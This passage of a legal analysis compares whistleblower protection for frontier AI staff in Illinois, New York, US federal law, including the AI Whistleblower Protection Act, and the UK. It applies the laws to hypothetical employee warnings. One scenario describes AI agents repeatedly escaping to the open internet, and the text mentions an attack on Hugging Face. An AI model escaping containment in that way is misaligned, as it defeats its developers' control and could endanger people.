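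The new act's copied threshold adds little because Illinois already protected reports of ordinary danger. The act expressly preserves the Whistleblower Act, so it does not reduce that older protection. A dismissed employee would normally have to sue under the Whistleblower Act anyway, because the new act creates no right to sue and its penalties do not cover retaliation.

A frontier developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making any report that the Whistleblower Act protects, including reports of non-catastrophic danger. This partly fills the gap in section 10. But the clause only forbids the company to "enter into" such contracts, so it might not affect an NDA signed before 2027.

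SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that protects any employee who, in good faith, reports or threatens to report a violation of the new AI act. The section's main clauses each specify who may receive the report, but this sentence does not. Read literally, it could protect an employee who tells a journalist, which may go much further than its drafters intended. A court might instead limit protection to reports made to the usual recipients, or require that the company actually broke the act, so relying on the sentence to go to the press would be risky.

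From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The clause on contracting organisations might then protect an employee who took a concern to a supervisor at the audit firm.

An apparent drafting mistake could discourage reports. The act exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20, and section 30 does not concern reports. A court could correct the mistake, but a cautious employee might wait for the legislature to fix it before reporting.

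### The four warnings in New York and Illinois

Suppose that the employees work for a large frontier developer and give their warnings after January 1, 2027.

The **explosives warning** probably has protection in both states, although it has none in California. The model is already public, and the tester can explain how someone could use it to kill people. The tester went straight to an agency, but in New York could argue that managers had seen the results and released the model anyway, or that the danger was imminent. Illinois does not require notice to the employer. Neither state extends the federal trade secret immunity to a report of a lawful danger, so the company could still threaten to sue. The tester could respond that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, an argument that is stronger in Illinois because retaliation there includes non-employment actions that would deter a reasonable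 worker from reporting.

The **cut-testing warning** may or may not be protected. A senior executive is a suitable recipient in both states, and the promise the company broke need not be a legal requirement. But a missing test does not show that the model is dangerous. The engineer would have a good case if an earlier version had failed the same test, but a poor one if the company had cut a routine check that every previous model had passed.

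The **open-internet warning** has a good chance of protection in New York, because section 740 covers reports made as part of the job. The red-teamer must still reasonably believe that the escapes endanger public health or safety. The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder for an employer to dismiss repeated escapes as harmless, but the red-teamer should explain how the agents could hurt people, for example by disrupting a hospital. In Illinois, the employer can also argue that a routine report is not whistleblowing. The statute does not exclude such reports, but it does not settle whether they count.

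The **broken-framework warning** has weaker protection in New York than in California. The company has broken the RAISE Act, but because the compliance officer went to the regulator, the officer must show that they first tried to tell a supervisor or that one of the five exceptions applies. In Illinois, the report clearly qualifies from January 1, 2028, when the duty to publish and follow a framework begins. Before then, the officer would need to report a misleading public statement about compliance, some other violation, or a substantial and specific danger.

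### How many AI staff these laws cover

There appears to be no public count of frontier AI staff by state. The Institute for Law & AI says that most people who work on frontier models are in California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have offices in New York City, so the number there is plausibly in the hundreds or low thousands. OpenAI and Anthropic together have roughly 9,300 staff at the latest count. If, for example, a tenth of them worked in New York, section 740 would cover about 930 people at those two companies. Illinois probably has far fewer frontier AI staff, since none of the leading developers has its headquarters there.

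## US federal law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

An AI engineer who works in Texas or Washington State generally cannot use the California, New York or Illinois statutes, so federal law matters more there. But Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private employers. Most Americans work at will, and Congress has made exceptions to that rule for one industry or subject at a time, often after a scandal. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal government employees. No federal statute specifically protects AI staff who raise concerns, so their warnings have to qualify under laws that Congress wrote for other problems.

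### Securities law

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of SEC rules. It covers reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft have long had this protection, and Anthropic's staff had it by the time the company listed in November 2026.

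Securities law protects staff who report a safety problem only if the problem also looks like fraud. If a listed company tells investors that it tests whether each of its models can help people make weapons, an evaluator who knows that the company skipped the tests can report a suspected deception of shareholders. If the company told investors nothing about testing, the evaluator probably has no claim, however dangerous the model is.

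An employee with a valid Sarbanes-Oxley claim is in a fairly strong position. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that employees need to prove only that their report contributed to their dismissal, not that the employer meant to retaliate. But they must complain to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, within 180 days.

Dodd-Frank offers more money and a direct route to court, and it can help staff at private companies too, since a private company can also defraud its investors. But it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC anything. He had also missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline. An AI employee who raises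 a concern with a manager first, as most whistleblowers do, therefore has no protection under Dodd-Frank if the company retaliates before they report to the SEC.

### Workplace safety and labour law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers to punish workers who complain about unsafe or unhealthy conditions at the workplace. The Labor Department's regulations expressly exclude complaints that concern only the safety of the general public. The Act would protect a technician who complained about dangerous wiring in a data centre, but not one who complained about a model that helps people make bombs. A worker who is punished has just 30 days to complain to OSHA and cannot sue the employer, because only the Labor Department can bring the case.

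The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It could protect a group of researchers who object to a contract that threatens their equity. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer can break the law merely by offering departing workers a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board often reverses such rulings when its membership changes. The act also excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and a warning about danger to the public is usually not about working conditions. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the Board refused to protect nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were concerned for the patients.

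Employees who criticise their employer's product risk dismissal even during a labour dispute. In the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), television technicians in dispute with their station handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. Courts could well treat a leaflet calling an employer's model unsafe the same way.

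### Companies with government contracts

Federal contracting laws are the federal laws most likely to protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law. Two statutes, one for defence contracts and one for most others, protect a contractor's employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". These statutes may matter to a large part of the industry, because in June and July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

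The employee may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the official who oversees the contract, a law enforcement agency, or someone at the company responsible for handling misconduct. Neither statute expressly requires the danger to come from the contracted work, but an employer could argue that Congress was concerned with how contractors spend public money, not with everything they sell. The statutes also exclude much intelligence work. They may protect some AI workers, though it would be unwise to rely on them without a lawyer.

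These statutes also have gaps. On May 21, 2026, the Senate passed S. 4631, which would ensure that whistleblowers who work for contractors remain protected when a federal employee orders reprisals against them (Congressional Record, 2026). That could matter if an official who wanted to keep a model in service pressed its developer to remove a critic.

### Nuclear plants, airlines and railways

Workers in some dangerous industries have much clearer rights. Railway workers have the clearest, because federal law protects good-faith reports of a "hazardous safety or security condition" without requiring them to identify a broken rule. The nuclear statute refers mainly to violations, but courts have read it broadly. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the statute protected a quality-control inspector who reported problems as part of his job. The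 court reasoned that nuclear regulation could not work if contractors could dismiss inspectors for finding faults. The same reasoning would apply well to AI safety testers.

The aviation statute, as written, covers information about suspected violations of aviation safety rules. That wording protects airline mechanics far better than it would protect AI staff, because AI staff have so few federal rules to cite.

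### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on May 15, 2025, with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would create a federal whistleblower statute specifically for AI staff and would protect two kinds of report.

The first concerns an *AI security vulnerability*, a security failure that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology "by theft or other means". "Emerging" means roughly as capable as the state of the art, so a lapse that exposed only an outdated model might not count. An engineer could report weak protection of a frontier model's weights without showing that anyone had stolen them or that the weak protection was illegal.

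The second concerns an *AI violation*, which can be either:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI; or
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second of these is danger-based protection, but the employee must believe both that a danger exists and that someone has failed to respond to it properly. A tester who reports a bad result on the day it appears may not yet have such a failure to point to. A sensible court would probably still protect the first person to raise the alarm, but the wording gives an employer an argument it would not have under New York's statute.

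The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. Someone at a small start-up would have the same rights as someone at OpenAI. Unpaid academics fall outside the bill because an employer must be someone who pays the worker. Staff at an outside testing firm might have a claim if their own firm punished them, but probably not if the lab cut off the firm's access.

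The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or any congressional committee. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to someone else at the company with authority to deal with the problem, so a worker who reported only internally, as Somers did, would be covered. The list leaves out journalists and independent evaluators. The bill also has no rule on duty speech (reports made as part of a worker's job), so courts would have to decide whether a tester's routine report is protected.

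### The complaint, the money and the contract

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The bill takes its burden of proof from the aviation statute, which uses the same two-step rule as California.

The bill also adopts the aviation statute's procedure, which gives workers 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill's longer limits, three years from when the worker learns the facts and six years from the retaliation, apply only to the court case. Because a worker must file the Labor Department complaint before going to court, one who waited four months could lose both routes. Congress could fix this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill, as it did in Sarbanes-Oxley.

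A worker who won a case under the bill would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For an engineer on the median Anthropic pay that Ganz and Koch report, a year out of work could bring about $1.1 million if "back pay" includes equity, or about half that if a court counted only cash. The bill doesn't specify which applies, though a worker could also claim lost shares as compensation.

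No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and a company could not force the worker into private arbitration before seeking relief. That would stop an employer from using an exit agreement like OpenAI's to defeat a claim. But the bill would not penalise an employer for asking people to sign such an agreement, and many employees would believe the contract was binding. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, therefore wants to add a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

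AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would also let a court grant an injunction once there was reasonable cause to find retaliation. Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department can already order an employer to take a worker back while the case continues. A court injunction could do more, such as stopping a company from cancelling shares.

Even with the ban on waivers, staff who disclose trade secrets may not be protected. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and federal trade secret immunity applies only when someone reports a suspected violation of law. An employer could argue that disclosing trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law was not a lawful act, even though the bill calls the underlying failure an "AI violation". Adding a sentence that extends the immunity to every report the bill protects would fix this.

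### Where the bills stood in December 2026

S. 1792 has attracted wide support but has made little progress. Bullock and Arnold noted in mid-2025 that industry had not pushed back much. They also pointed out that Jay Obernolte, who introduced the House version with Ted Lieu, had led the effort in Congress to override state AI laws. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, lists the Anti-Fraud Coalition, Public Knowledge and the National Employment Law Project among the backers. But the bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a co-sponsor. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December.

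Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route through the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They submitted amendment 6115 on June 24, and it "was ordered to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), which means senators could take it up later but had not yet adopted or rejected it. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections nearly identical to those of S. 1792. They say it adds coverage for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

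By mid-October, the full House had passed a defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Amendment 6115 appears not to have received a vote by early December. Negotiators could still put its text into the final bill. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 has to start again.

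*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a much broader draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would protect fewer warnings than S. 1792. It copies most of that bill's procedure and remedies but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law and leaves out security vulnerabilities. It also adds a puzzling reference to disclosures protected under the statute for federal employees, which covers warnings of substantial and specific dangers. A court might read this as protecting AI staff who warn of such dangers, or might decide that a private employee cannot make a disclosure under a statute about government staff. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) mentions only violations of federal AI law, which would help an employer argue for the narrower reading.

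The draft would also help by obliging large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee who reported a breach of it would be reporting a violation of federal law. But for three years the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not general laws. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should therefore stay in force, while SB 53's whistleblower chapter might not.

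DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the text as a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers expected it to fail because parts of industry and some members of Congress opposed it.

Trahan has since put forward the FRONTIER Act. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face attack. Such rules could help whistleblowers even without a whistleblower clause, because section 1102.5 already protects Californian employees who report violations of federal law. But the revised act sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December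 2026). Transformer lists two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three was law by December 4, and none would override stronger state laws.

### The White House accord

The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026 does not give staff legal protection. It is voluntary, so an employee dismissed for reporting a broken commitment cannot sue under it. Breaking the accord does not by itself violate any law, so a report of the breach would not normally qualify for protection under laws that cover only reports of legal violations.

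An employee might get around this if the company misled the public about keeping its commitments. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and an employee in California could report a suspected deception under section 1102.5. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Staff could take concerns to these auditors, but whistleblower law would not protect disclosures made to them.

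### The argument over danger-based protection

Experts disagree about what is dangerous in AI, so employers have good reason to worry about a law that protects reports of danger. They have no rulebook to check before disciplining someone. The law firm Wiley makes a similar complaint in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* about a proposed AI reporting scheme at the Defense Department. The firm calls the scheme's definitions "incredibly broad", objects that "harms" is not defined, and fears that combining such a scheme with whistleblower protection could slow the department's use of AI. S. 1792 defines danger more narrowly, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether a company had responded "appropriately".

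Supporters answer that the employee's belief has to be reasonable, and that courts have long judged this for federal employees. The usual test is whether a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reach the same conclusion. This gives employers some protection against fanciful claims, but results are still hard to predict because cases about police patrols or hospital conditions offer little guidance on how to read a model evaluation. The strongest practical answer may be that S. 1792 does not require companies to change a product or stop a release. Bullock and Arnold stress that companies only have to refrain from punishing the person who reported the concern.

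Leaks are more worrying when a report contains model designs or instructions for a weapon. The federal employee statute is quite permissive about leaks to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights to save money. The Supreme Court ruled for him because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure, although an agency regulation did. S. 1792 would not protect an AI worker who went to a reporter, so it creates much less risk of such leaks.

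The bill still carries some risk because it lets a worker take dangerous details to any of 535 members of Congress and does not require the recipient to keep them secret. Congress could designate a secure office to receive technical evidence and still let workers tell other officials that a danger exists. AIWI's proposal to protect public disclosures when other channels have failed, or when a danger is imminent and serious, would again raise much of the companies' objection. The proposal would be easier to defend if it protected disclosure of the warning but not of weapon instructions or model weights.

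The third objection is that staff will present policy disagreements as dangers. A researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast may sincerely believe that every new model endangers the public. Federal employment law addresses a similar problem by excluding complaints about lawful policy decisions from its definition of a disclosure, unless the employee reasonably believes the complaint reveals one of the listed wrongs or dangers. In *LaChance v. White* (1999), a case about an Air Force employee's criticism of an education programme, a federal appeals court held that debatable differences of opinion over policy do not show gross mismanagement.

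S. 1792 has no exclusion for policy disputes, but its requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" would exclude many of the same complaints. A general objection to developing AI too quickly would probably not qualify for protection. A report that a particular model helps untrained people make explosives would not become a policy dispute just because managers had decided to release the model. Copying the federal exclusion into the bill would take little protection away from whistleblowers and might reassure employers.

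The case for danger-based protection is stronger than the case against it, at least for reports to managers and government. The federal record alone does not prove this, because government agencies do not compete with one another and have fewer trade secrets. But railways are private businesses whose workers already have the right to report hazards.

### The four warnings under federal law

Suppose that the four employees cannot use any state whistleblower statute.

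The **explosives warning** has little protection at present because it does not concern fraud or the tester's own workplace. If the company has a federal contract, the contractor statutes may protect the tester, but only if the agency that received the report is on their list. A law enforcement agency would qualify, but a public safety agency without law enforcement powers might not. Under S. 1792 the tester would have a strong claim, because the company knew of a specific danger and released the model anyway. The main uncertainty would be whether the report had to include trade secrets.

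The **cut-testing warning** is probably unprotected today unless the company is listed and misled investors about its testing. In that case, Sarbanes-Oxley could protect the engineer's complaint to an executive. The executive would also be an eligible recipient under S. 1792, but breaking an unpublished promise does not violate federal law, so the engineer would need evidence of a substantial and specific danger, such as an earlier version's failure in the same test.

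The **open-internet warning** also has weak protection currently. The contractor statutes might protect the red-teamer if the manager was responsible for dealing with misconduct and the escapes were dangerous enough. S. 1792 would let the red-teamer argue that repeated escapes that managers had done nothing about were a failure to respond to a danger. The red-teamer could also argue that the same weakness was a security vulnerability because it might let someone steal the model. But the employer could answer that this was a routine report and that the company had not yet had a chance to respond.

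The **broken-framework warning** is the easiest to protect in California but hard to protect under federal law. A breach of a state's AI law is not a federal violation, either now or under S. 1792. Sarbanes-Oxley might apply if the company is listed and its published framework misled investors, but the compliance officer would have to report to a federal agency, not a state one. Under S. 1792, the officer could report to either a federal or a state agency, but would have to show a reasonable belief that the missing tests or controls left a specific danger unaddressed. The Great American AI Act would protect the officer more directly once its own framework duty took effect, up to a year after enactment.

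## The United Kingdom: danger to health or safety counts, but to whom can staff report?

British workers already have the kind of protection that S. 1792 would give AI staff in the United States. Since July 1999, workers in any industry have been able to report a danger to someone's health or safety without identifying a broken law. The right comes from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblowing sections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*.

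These sections matter for frontier AI largely because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A safety researcher there might find that an unreleased model can help people with no chemistry training make a toxic gas, while managers plan to release it behind a filter that the researcher thinks is easy to get around. The researcher can almost certainly warn a manager without losing legal protection. Taking the warning to the government is riskier, because the law favours reports to regulators and Britain has no AI regulator.

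### What a worker may report

Section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers a disclosure of information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show past, present or likely future wrongdoing or harm of a listed kind:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
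- a danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment, which joined the list on April 6, 2026, according to VinciWorks' *Protected whistleblowing disclosures*;
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these.

Under British law, a danger to one person is enough, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people. The British text also lacks New York's words "substantial and specific". AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that AI whistleblower laws cover dangers to public safety, health and national security, however the harm might come about. British law already does this for health and safety, but it doesn't list national security.

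In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about breaches of legal obligations, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as "more probable than not". On that reading, a researcher who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe from some future model may have no protection. The toxic gas warning is stronger because section 43B refers to people being *endangered*, not hurt. A public model that explains how to make the gas arguably endangers people before anyone uses it.

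The worker also has to give facts. As an appeal tribunal once explained, reporting that nobody had cleaned a hospital's wards for two weeks discloses information, but merely complaining that the hospital was ignoring safety requirements does not. Saying only "This model is unsafe" might therefore not count as disclosing information, whereas a short description of the test results would.

The public-interest test is rarely a problem for safety warnings. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), an estate agent complained that his employer had manipulated its accounts to cut the commission of about 100 managers, including him. The Court of Appeal let his claim stand. A warning about a danger to the public should pass the test more easily than his complaint did.

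A British worker can also present many dangers as breaches of law. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public, as far as reasonably practicable, from health and safety risks created by their business. In a 1993 case about Legionella bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. No court appears to have applied section 3 to an AI model's output. But the Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) that a worker who reasonably misreads the law keeps their protection.

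The wrongdoer does not have to be the employer, and section 43B expressly includes breaches of foreign law. A London employee could therefore report that a company had broken California's SB 53 by departing from its published safety framework.

### Who counts as a worker

The Act protects employees, agency staff and many individual contractors, including former ones. A researcher serving out a long notice period still counts as an employee. But the Act generally excludes people who run their own business with the company as a client, such as a freelance tester who works for several labs. Unpaid academics have no protection either.

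Most job applicants are not protected either. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, describes a Court of Appeal ruling that applicants outside the National Health Service cannot claim whistleblowing protection, and that any change is up to Parliament. A lab could therefore reject a researcher because of warnings they gave at a previous employer, and the researcher would have no whistleblowing claim against it. The government is consulting on whether to protect more groups. A separate consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026), covers employment status in general and could also change which contractors qualify for protection.

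### Who may receive the warning

The conditions become stricter as a warning moves away from the employer. The text of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* sets four main levels:

| Recipient | What the worker must show beyond section 43B |
|---|---|
| The employer | Nothing more |
| A prescribed person (an outside body on an official list) | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit |
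| Anyone else, including the press | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true; no motive of personal gain; a reasonable decision to disclose; and one of three preconditions |
| Anyone else, if the matter is "exceptionally serious" | The same, but without the preconditions |

Workers need to meet only one of the three preconditions. They must have already told the employer or a prescribed person, reasonably fear retaliation for telling either, or reasonably expect the employer to hide or destroy evidence. The last precondition applies only if no prescribed person covers the matter. Workers can also take a concern to their own lawyer, with no extra conditions.

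An email to a manager meets the easiest test. The Act does not exclude reports that are part of the worker's job, and it covers information the manager already has if the worker draws attention to it.

A report to an outsider can also count as a report to the employer if the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorised. Companies typically use this rule for external hotlines. OpenAI had assigned Tomek Korbak to talk to METR, an outside evaluator. A worker in London with a similar assignment might argue that it was such a procedure. A tribunal might disagree, because briefing an evaluator is not obviously a way of raising concerns. A lab could remove the doubt by naming the evaluator in its whistleblowing policy.

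Workers who go to the press take a much larger risk. To decide whether doing so was reasonable, a tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem was, and how the employer responded to any earlier report. The Act does not define "exceptionally serious". A model that helps people make toxic gas may well qualify, but the researcher would not know until a tribunal ruled.

### No AI body on the list

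The official list names more than 60 organisations and individuals, each for particular matters, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for financial firms. No entry specifically covers AI safety, and the AI Security Institute does not appear to be on the list. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, assigned it to evaluate AI systems and do research to inform policy, whereas most listed bodies oversee an industry.

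The institute's staff could probably judge the toxic gas evidence better than any other British officials, since they test frontier models. But a researcher who sends them the evidence has to meet the same legal conditions as one who sends it to a newspaper. A tribunal would be much more likely to find the institute a reasonable choice than a newspaper, but the researcher would still have to meet one of the preconditions unless the danger was exceptionally serious. The safest course is to tell a manager first, though this also warns the employer.

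Staff have an easier legal route to less expert recipients. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, is a prescribed person for dangers to the public that arise from people's work. So are local councils, which inspect most offices. Read literally, their entries on the list of prescribed persons cover a dangerous model, because people built it at work. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, for any matter on the list. The researcher only has to reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's remit.

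This route is untested for AI, and an MP or a council inspector may not know what to do with a model evaluation. It could even hurt a worker who went to the press because they feared the company would destroy evidence. The employer could argue that HSE covered the danger, so the worker could not rely on that fear to justify the disclosure.

Ministers could add the institute to the list by order, without a new Act. The main argument against this is that the institute relies on labs for voluntary access to their models, and labs may share less with a body that also collects complaints from their staff. Another objection is that the institute has no power to stop a release. A separate disclosure team within the institute could ease the first problem. MPs have no power to stop a release either, and they are already on the list.

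### Gagging clauses, confidence and official secrets

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer, including an exit or settlement agreement, to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A London researcher leaving under a contract like OpenAI's old one, which banned criticism of the company, could still warn the Health and Safety Executive about a dangerous model. But the ban could apply to an opinion piece about the company's strategy, because that would not be a protected disclosure.

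Section 43J applies only if all the other conditions are met, so a worker who goes to a journalist cannot be sure the NDA is void until a tribunal decides whether going to the press was reasonable.

An employer can also sue for breach of confidence, which does not require a contract. Judges allow a public-interest defence, which can apply even when the danger disclosed is lawful. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former technicians gave a newspaper internal papers that raised doubts about a breath-testing device used by the police. The company had done nothing wrong, but the Court of Appeal refused to block publication because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions. An AI evaluator could make a similar argument about a model that fails its safety tests.

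The defence also depends on who receives the information. In *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers* (1984), the Court of Appeal thought that the police or racing's governing body could deal with secretly recorded phone calls just as well as a newspaper could. An AI worker would therefore have a much better defence for giving weapon-related test results to officials than for publishing them.

Staff who handle state secrets have far less freedom to report concerns. A disclosure does not qualify under section 43B if making it is a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, government contractors and officials commit a crime if they make certain damaging disclosures about defence or intelligence without authority. The House of Lords confirmed in *R v Shayler* (2002) that the main offences have no public-interest defence. If the DeepMind researcher learned about the danger from classified material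 during joint tests with the government, they would need to raise it through an authorised channel.

The campaign group Protect objected that the 2022 National Security Bill could apply to whistleblowers who exposed a trade secret, and that it lacked a public-interest defence despite the Law Commission's earlier recommendations. The bill became law in 2023. Its trade secret offence requires a link to a foreign power, so an ordinary report to a British regulator should fall outside it.

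### Proof, interim relief and delay

A dismissal is automatically unfair if a protected disclosure was the only or main reason for it. This is harder to prove than in California, where the disclosure only has to contribute to the dismissal. For lesser harm, such as a lost bonus, a British worker only needs to show that the disclosure materially influenced how the employer treated them. Employees who have not worked long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim must prove the reason for their dismissal themselves.

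Tribunals can reject a false explanation for a dismissal. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager who wanted to punish a whistleblower made her look like a poor performer, and another manager honestly believed this and dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that her whistleblowing was the real reason for the dismissal. But in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a bank had dismissed its head of financial audit for how she criticised a colleague, not for the concerns she had raised. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals, the employer would probably rely on *Kong* and argue that it had dismissed staff for mishandling information, not for raising concerns.

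The closest remedy to SB 53's injunction is *interim relief*. Within seven days of dismissal, an employee can ask a tribunal to keep the contract in force until the final hearing. The employee must show a "pretty good chance" of winning. If the tribunal grants the order, an employer that refuses to take the employee back must keep paying them, and the employee keeps the money even if they later lose. The order also preserves other benefits of employment, which could arguably include shares that are still vesting. Seven days is very little time to find a lawyer and gather evidence.

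Compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal has no upper limit, while ordinary unfair dismissal awards were capped at £118,223 in 2025. Littler's *UK Employment Status Shake-Up Proposed* notes that the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for uncapped ordinary claims after six months' service, so some AI staff may soon have less need to prove that they were whistleblowers. Tribunals can reduce a whistleblowing award by up to 25% for bad faith, according to MyLawyer's *What qualifies as disclosure?*, but a bad motive does not remove protection.

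Large awards can take years. The cardiologist Raj Mattu, who had warned about patient safety at a Coventry hospital, received £1.22 million in 2016, more than five years after his dismissal. Kam Jhuti also waited over five years from her dismissal to the Supreme Court's ruling. Delays may get worse, because *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) describes a "massive rise" in tribunal claims. The experts disagree about whether the cause is better reporting channels, worse corporate governance or AI tools that make complaints quicker to draft.

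Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that workers have six months, up from three, to bring most claims about events on or after October 1, 2026. The seven-day limit for seeking interim relief has not changed.

### What may change

The Employment Rights Act 2025 also restricts NDAs, but the new rules concern harassment and discrimination, so they don't apply to a contract that stops an engineer from discussing a dangerous model. The government was still consulting on the detailed regulations in April 2026. Hill Dickinson's *Make Work Pay* (2026) lists NDAs among the reforms due in stages through 2026 and 2027.

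A broader review of whistleblowing law opened on October 12, 2026. Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) invites responses until January 8, 2027. According to Osborne Clarke, the government is considering whether to:

- clarify whether the existing categories of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks;
- drop the requirement that workers reasonably believe a report to a prescribed person is substantially true;
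- extend the interim relief deadline to 14 days;
- require private employers with at least 50 staff to maintain whistleblowing procedures and follow up reports.

Dropping the "substantially true" requirement could help AI staff most, because early test results are often ambiguous. An evaluator could report a worrying result to HSE without first deciding whether it was accurate. But the change would not help anyone who went to the AI Security Institute unless ministers also added the institute to the list of prescribed persons. *Appendices A to K*, which accompany an earlier review for the government, include a suggestion to create more prescribed persons for particular sectors.

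The government has not committed to any of this, and Osborne Clarke expects it to respond in 2027. Ministers say they want a framework that is "simple for workers and employers to understand and use" (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *'Moral hazard'*). In February, the employment minister Kate Dearden answered a parliamentary question about oversight by pointing to the existing protection from dismissal and other harm. She also acknowledged concerns about how well the framework works (Dearden, 2026, *Public Sector*).

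Critics think the present law helps people only after the harm has happened. Protect's *A consultation on whistleblowing law has today been announced by the Government* says that over 70% of people who contact its advice line report victimisation. That figure doesn't measure how common retaliation is, because people who have suffered it are the most likely to call. Protect's stronger complaint, in *Responding to the publication of the government’s Employment Rights Bill*, is that people who receive a warning have no general duty to investigate it. Protect (2025) estimates that ignoring whistleblowers in three British scandals, including the Post Office's wrongful prosecutions of its branch managers, cost taxpayers at least £426 million. The proposed follow-up duty would partly address this complaint but would not require a formal investigation of every report.

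Some campaigners, including the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer, want an independent Office of the Whistleblower to set standards, receive reports and support people who suffer retaliation. AI staff could report to it when no existing regulator covers their concern, though it would need technical experts to assess their evidence. The government has not adopted the idea, and it is not among the options that Osborne Clarke describes.

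The consultation also covers financial rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office. A tester with evidence of a dangerous model would get no reward unless the case also involved serious fraud, bribery or corruption.

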